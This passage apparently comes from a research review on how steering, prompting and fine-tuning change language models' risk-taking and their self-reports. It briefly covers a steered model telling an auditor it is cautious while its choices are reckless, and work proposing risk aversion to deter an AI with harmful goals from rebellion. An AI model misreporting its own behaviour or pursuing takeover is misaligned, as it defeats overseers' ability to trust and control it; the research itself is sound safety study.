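In the two-number example, *v* is (4, 3) and large quantities correspond to *q* = (0, 1). The dot product *v* · *q* is 3, so the cleaned direction is *v* − 3*q* = (4, 0), which contains only boldness.

After this cleaning, the task instructions kept 32% of their effect on the games (interval 18% to 47%), or only 14% under a different averaging method in the appendix. The team could not distinguish the remaining effect from that of a random push at any strength they tried. Removing the quantity features caused most of the loss, while removing the rating format made no difference. The statements of intent written for the card game lost about 63% of their effect on it, even though they don't ask for as many cards as possible.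 The directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect, and the effects on the questionnaires fell to about 65% of their original size.

Removing "many cards" in this test may also remove part of a real change in risk-taking, because players in the card game take risk by turning over many cards. The team accepts that such cues may belong to the intended strategy. A task in which the larger number is the cautious answer would show whether steering changes risk-taking or only the preference for larger numbers, but in both of the team's games the larger number is always the risky answer.

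Even so, the result weakens the best evidence for a shared attitude. When a model turns over more cards after an instruction and also describes itself as more daring, the two changes may be separate responses to different parts of the text.

### Separate directions for words and actions

Kocielnik and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The directions that changed behavior in the games were nearly at right angles to those that changed questionnaire answers. After the researchers removed everything the game-changing directions shared with the questionnaire-changing ones, the directions derived from task instructions kept 97% of their effect on the games, and those derived from the model's own choices kept 92%.

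The researchers conclude that the gap between what a model reports and what it does comes from different internal representations, not merely from differences between the two tests. Steering makes the comparison fairer than prompting does, but it can't make the two tests put the model into the same state. Steering that has an effect at the end of a questionnaire item may have none at the end of a question about cards.

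Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence that directions represent separate dispositions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes directions for five traits, including autonomy and risk calibration, with cosine similarities no higher than 0.086. Steering along them still had overlapping effects on behaviour, which the paper attributes to a single tendency towards agency. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, however, the directions also had different effects, which is much better evidence of separate dispositions than their geometry.

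Directions that are separate where the researchers add them can still depend on shared processing later. When the researchers removed the own-choice directions from the model's activations throughout its processing, instead of from the steering direction, the task instructions had only 29% of their original effect on the questionnaire answers. The researchers do not interpret this dependence. In a similar test, removing the 12 surface features from the activations eliminated nearly all steering of the questionnaire answers, possibly because it disrupted the model's ability to produce ratings at all.

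Steering could also move self-report and behaviour in opposite directions in all four models. An auditor who asks a steered model how much risk it takes could therefore be told that it is cautious when its choices are reckless. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which the developers of most leading models don't give to outsiders.

### Why personas in prompts can still change choices

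These null results seem to conflict with several experiments on prompts. Big Five wording changed how far Llama 3.3 70B foraged towards a predator, openness changed GPT-4o's lottery prices, and neuroticism changed GPT-4's investments. To compare the two methods, Kocielnik and colleagues put the texts behind their directions into the system prompt. With *b* as the swing in the games and *s* as the swing on the questionnaires, they calculated the share of the total effect that fell on behaviour:

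b / (|b| + |s|)

A share of 0.5 means that both changed equally. These are the medians:

| Text | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Risk descriptions and Big Five profile | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The texts ranked similarly under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The researchers conclude that weak steering can't explain the gap, since descriptions of people mostly change self-report even when they are given in a prompt.

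The games' share of the combined effect on games and questionnaires shows the balance between the two effects, but not their size. A share of 0.15 means that the effect on the games was about 18% as large as the effect on the questionnaires, which could still be noticeable if the questionnaires changed a lot. At the standard strength, a prompt typically changed the models 11 times as much as steering did. For the text about thrill-seekers, steering had only 1% of the prompt's effect on the games at that strength, and 7% at eight times that strength.

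All 12 combinations of model and description made play in the games riskier when the description was in the prompt. OLMo's share was 0.44 for the Big Five profile, even though that profile contains no risk vocabulary. The comparison doesn't show whether each effect would have passed the threshold used for steering. Still, the 0 of 40 result is best read as a finding about fairly weak steering derived from descriptions, and it doesn't establish that a persona in a prompt leaves gambling unchanged.

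The prompt can also override steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model picked the five statements out of ten that best described it, and steering shifted its choices between extraverted and introverted statements. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength.

A prompt can also help a model turn a trait into behaviour. Borman and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make all its actions fit its traits, so the personality description became an instruction about behaviour. GPT-4o reasoned step by step before it priced each lottery, so it could first work out what an unimaginative person would do. Kocielnik and colleagues read the answer without any reasoning beforehand. They suggest that a prompt acts partly as a behavioural instruction, which fits their finding that prompts shifted the balance towards behaviour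 in 21 of 28 cases.

All four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may connect curiosity or anxiety with gambling more readily. Each decision was a single number given in advance, so the experiment can't show whether a trait changes how a model reacts to a loss or when it stops. The card scores could miss a change from four cards to eight, because it might barely affect the odds of turning over more than 16. Models rarely answered the BART question with a bare number, so its scores are based on about 4% of the probability. The DOSPERT swings are hard to compare across models, because dividing by the random swings increased the differences between models instead of reducing them.

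The experiment covers only risk-taking, so it doesn't show that other traits have the same gap. A good next test would use Llama 3.3 70B, the model from the foraging game, because its weights are open. Researchers could build a steering direction from the Big Five descriptions that changed the model's foraging, then compare steering with prompting in the same game. If the prompt made the model forage closer to the predator but even strong steering did not, neither model size nor the choice of game could explain the difference.

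## Fine-tuning models on risky or cautious choices

Unlike prompting and steering, fine-tuning needs no intervention at test time. Researchers can train a model on one kind of choice and test it on another without telling it in the prompt how much risk to take. This is a stronger test of whether a risk attitude carries over, because the model can't just follow a persona's wording. How strong the test is still depends on how much the test choices differ from the training examples.

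### Fitting utility functions to lottery choices

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated 20,000 choices between two lotteries. For each lottery, they drew an average payoff between $100 and $1,000, a smaller prize, and the probability of winning the larger prize. These three values determine the larger prize. For example, if the average is $300, the smaller prize is $100 and the chance of winning the larger prize is 40%, the larger prize is $600. In half of the choices, the two lotteries had the same average payoff and differed only in variability.

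They tested six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The other two were a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 and a Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Before changing any model's attitude, the team checked whether a standard utility function could predict its choices. If U(R) and U(S) are the expected utilities of the riskier and the safer lottery, the probability of choosing the riskier one is:

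P(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(R) − U(S))))

A large β means the model nearly always picks the lottery with the higher utility. The best function predicted 94% of new choices for the instruction-tuned Llama and 83% for the instruction-tuned Qwen, but only 60% to 75% for the other four models. Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models come closer to standard utility theory.

These fits have problems, though. The base and instruction-tuned Qwen models have identical accuracies for six of the seven functions, which looks like a copying error. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the 94% comes from the Epstein-Zin function, which economists designed for decisions over time, while the simpler constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function reaches only 56%. In a one-off lottery, the two functions rank gambles the same way if they have the same risk-aversion coefficient, so they should predict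 the same choices. The gap is probably due to a failure to fit the CRRA function.

Even before any fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned Llama was more cautious than the instruction-tuned Qwen in lotteries but less cautious on a questionnaire. The fitted coefficients imply that Llama would price an even chance of $100 or $200 at about $123 and Qwen at about $145. On the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, Llama scored 25.6 and Qwen 22.7, where higher means more tolerant.

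Both instruction-tuned models scored lower on the scale than their base versions. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reports that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty similarly increased risk aversion in economic tasks across 50 models. Developers can therefore make a model more cautious without training it on lotteries.

### Training towards a target attitude

Wang and colleagues next used utility functions with chosen parameters to decide between the lotteries, and trained the models to make the same decisions. Three of their six targets were CRRA functions:

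u(x) = (x^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or log x if θ = 1

A target with θ = 1 is moderately risk-averse and values an even chance of $100 or $200 at $141. One with θ = −5 is strongly risk-seeking and values the same gamble at $179.

The team first put up to 40 of a target's choices in the prompt and told the model to follow the risk attitude they showed. Adding more examples didn't improve its predictions. Fine-tuning worked much better. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the target's choice, accuracy on new lotteries ranged from 58% to 97%. With direct preference optimisation, which also makes the rejected choice less likely, accuracy ranged from 85% to 98% and was higher than with supervised fine-tuning in 32 of 36 combinations of model and target. A perfect copy of a target would score between 94% and almost 100%, because the targets' choices include some randomness.

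To test transfer, the team offered the models four lotteries at once. After direct preference optimisation, the models agreed with the target 71% to 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But a model that had only learned to look for the largest number might do as well, because the target with θ = −5 usually prefers the lottery with the largest prize, whether there are two lotteries or four.

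### From lotteries to questionnaires

The Grable and Lytton scale is a more demanding test. These are the average scores for models with a persona in the prompt, and for models trained on lotteries and tested without one:

| | No persona | Cautious persona | Aggressive persona | Trained, θ = 1 | Trained, θ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 24.9 | 28.9 |
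| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 | 26.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

In all six models, risk-seeking training on lotteries led to a higher questionnaire score than risk-averse training. The difference was only about 4 to 6 points, however, compared with 8 to 29 for switching from a cautious to an aggressive persona. The personas, such as a retiree who can't afford any losses, practically determine the answers.

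The effect of training is also small for such an extreme target. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and three gambles, including a 5% chance of $100,000. A chooser with θ = −5 would take that 5% chance and should score near the top of the scale, but the trained models scored between 28 and 31, close to the middle. This question is a choice among lotteries, so some of the increase may come from questions that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues report only total scores, so readers can't check this.

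They also gave DOSPERT to the base Qwen2.5 7B and three versions trained on CRRA targets. The risk-seeking version rated itself the most likely to take financial risks, while the versions' ratings differed much less in the other four areas of life. Several of the financial items are about gambling, such as betting a day's income on a horse race, so they are fairly similar to lotteries.

The risk-seeking version also rated the activities as less risky than the other versions did. It gave higher numbers on one scale and lower numbers on the other, so a general preference for large numbers can't explain its ratings. A utility function determines how much risk to accept, and the training contained nothing about how dangerous anything is. The model therefore seems to have learned more than the target's attitude to risk, perhaps something closer to the outlook of a bold person.

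These questionnaire results don't show that the trained models would also take more risk with a portfolio or in a card game. In Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiments, directions that changed a model's questionnaire answers often did not affect how it played.

### Self-description after training on choices

Another way to test a fine-tuned model is to ask it what it has learned. Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), with models that had never been trained to describe themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the same setting with Gemma 2 9B. They trained it to make risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, and then asked three kinds of question:

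- whether it prefers risk or safety, in one word
- how it thinks its developers have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries, in one word
- what its risk predisposition is, from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking)

All of its answers counted as accurate. A tiny change to the model was enough. If *x* is the input to one part of a layer and *W* its original weights, the altered output is:

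h = Wx + c(a · x)b

The training adjusts only two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. Since *a* · *x* is a single number, the change always moves the output along the same direction, *b*. Replacing this change with a fixed steering direction also produced perfect scores.

By contrast, Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions built from their models' own play barely changed the questionnaire answers. The fine-tuning examples may explain the difference. They offer a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed reward, which is more or less what the words "risk" and "safety" mean, while a round of a card game only involves deciding how many cards to turn over.

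For the same reason, a perfect score is weak evidence of a general attitude. "Risk or safety?" is a choice between a risky and a safe answer, and a model that has learned to pick the risky option would say "risk". The question about fine-tuning is harder to explain this way, but Bozoukov and colleagues don't report separate scores for the three kinds of question. They also report no scores for an untrained model or one trained on cautious choices. The nearest thing to a control is a larger Qwen model steered with directions from training on insecure code. Only 10% to 11% of its answers counted as accurate descriptions of risk-taking, so altering a model isn't enough by itself to produce a high score.

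### From small stakes to enormous ones

Newer work trains models to be cautious as a safety measure. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) argues that an AI system with harmful goals would be less dangerous if it were risk-averse about resources, because it would prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the caution has to carry over to far larger ones.

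Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with a target that has constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Under this target, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. Its utility is almost flat above a few hundred dollars, so a 50% chance of an unlimited fortune, with nothing otherwise, is still worth at most −100 × ln 0.5, or about $69.

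After training Qwen3 8B at low stakes, Zhang and colleagues offered it gambles over astronomically large amounts. The untrained model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. The rate rose to about 70% with supervised fine-tuning, 52% with direct preference optimisation and 39% with activation steering. They saw similar effects in two other Qwen3 sizes and in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't consider the caution consistent enough to rely on.

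The range of stakes is impressive, but the format stays the same and the correct answers become simpler. When every prize is enormous, a larger one adds little value, so the target choice is mostly the option with the smaller chance of a bad outcome. A model could learn to pick that option from small gambles without learning how to weigh risk against return.

### Training on a description instead of lotteries

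Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to be risk-averse without using lottery menus. They wrote descriptions of a cautious character, each with eight to 13 first-person statements, including the utility function above and "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the description in its prompt acted as the teacher. The model being trained, the student, did not see the description. It answered 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20% raise. Training then moved the probability the student gave each word in its answers towards the probability the teacher gave it.

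The team tested the students on Zhang and colleagues' gambles. These are the shares of choices that match the target, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes:

| | Untrained | Description in prompt | Trained on description | Supervised fine-tuning on lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% |
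| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 47% |

The Gemma students chose about as cautiously as their teachers, although they had never seen such a menu in training. The Qwen students improved much less. The comparison with lottery training is somewhat unfair, because the table shows the best of 12 descriptions for each model but only one lottery training run. A variant of lottery training in which some options were exactly tied reached 89% on Gemma 4 31B.

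The content of the description clearly matters. When Dhoot and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B on a risk-seeking character, it made the cautious choice 3% of the time, compared with 14% for the untrained model. Training it on an unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral collection, gave 19%, close to the untrained rate. Statements about identity ("I am risk-averse") also worked better in this model than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control..."), with average scores of 80% and 57%.

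### Other formats and other people's money

The next tests presented the decision in four other formats. The model had to choose in the middle of a longer piece of work, act through a software tool, interpret words such as "likely", or divide a budget. On average across these formats, the best Qwen students made the target's choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the same models trained on lotteries. In the Gemma models, lottery training did as well or better. When dividing a budget, however, lottery-trained models often reused the answer template from their training and put everything into the gamble, as we would expect if they had learned to answer menus rather than to be cautious.

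Oddly, the Qwen students did much better on these formats than on the original menus, possibly because of the prompts. The menus came with instructions to think briefly and return only a label, while the new tests, like the training, did not. The description also calls for writing out the calculation before choosing, which the menu instructions discourage.

Gemma 4 31B learned to be cautious but not how cautious to be. In a further test with 64 gambles that the target would accept and a more cautious chooser would refuse, it refused all 64. A model can therefore score highly on the main test by following a rule as crude as "take the safe option".

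However, this student didn't apply its caution everywhere. Its rate of target choices rose from 23% to 81% when the stakes were its own GPU hours (computing time), but only from 21% to 26% when the money belonged to a user, and not at all when lives were at stake. Dhoot and colleagues treat all three as tests of transfer, but the description limits the caution to the model's own resources, so the small change for a user's money is arguably correct. The version trained on lotteries with ties showed the opposite pattern, making the target choice 54% of the time for GPU hours and 81% for a user's money. Gemma 4 12B was less selective, and its rate for a user's money rose from 23% to 57%.

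Training on the description also changed what the models said about themselves. The Gemma students and Qwen3.8 27B agreed more often with cautious statements, such as preferring government bonds to shares. All four models also favoured immediate rewards more, which aren't mentioned in the description. The kind of side effect that Ren and colleagues found therefore still occurs when the persona is taken out of the prompt.
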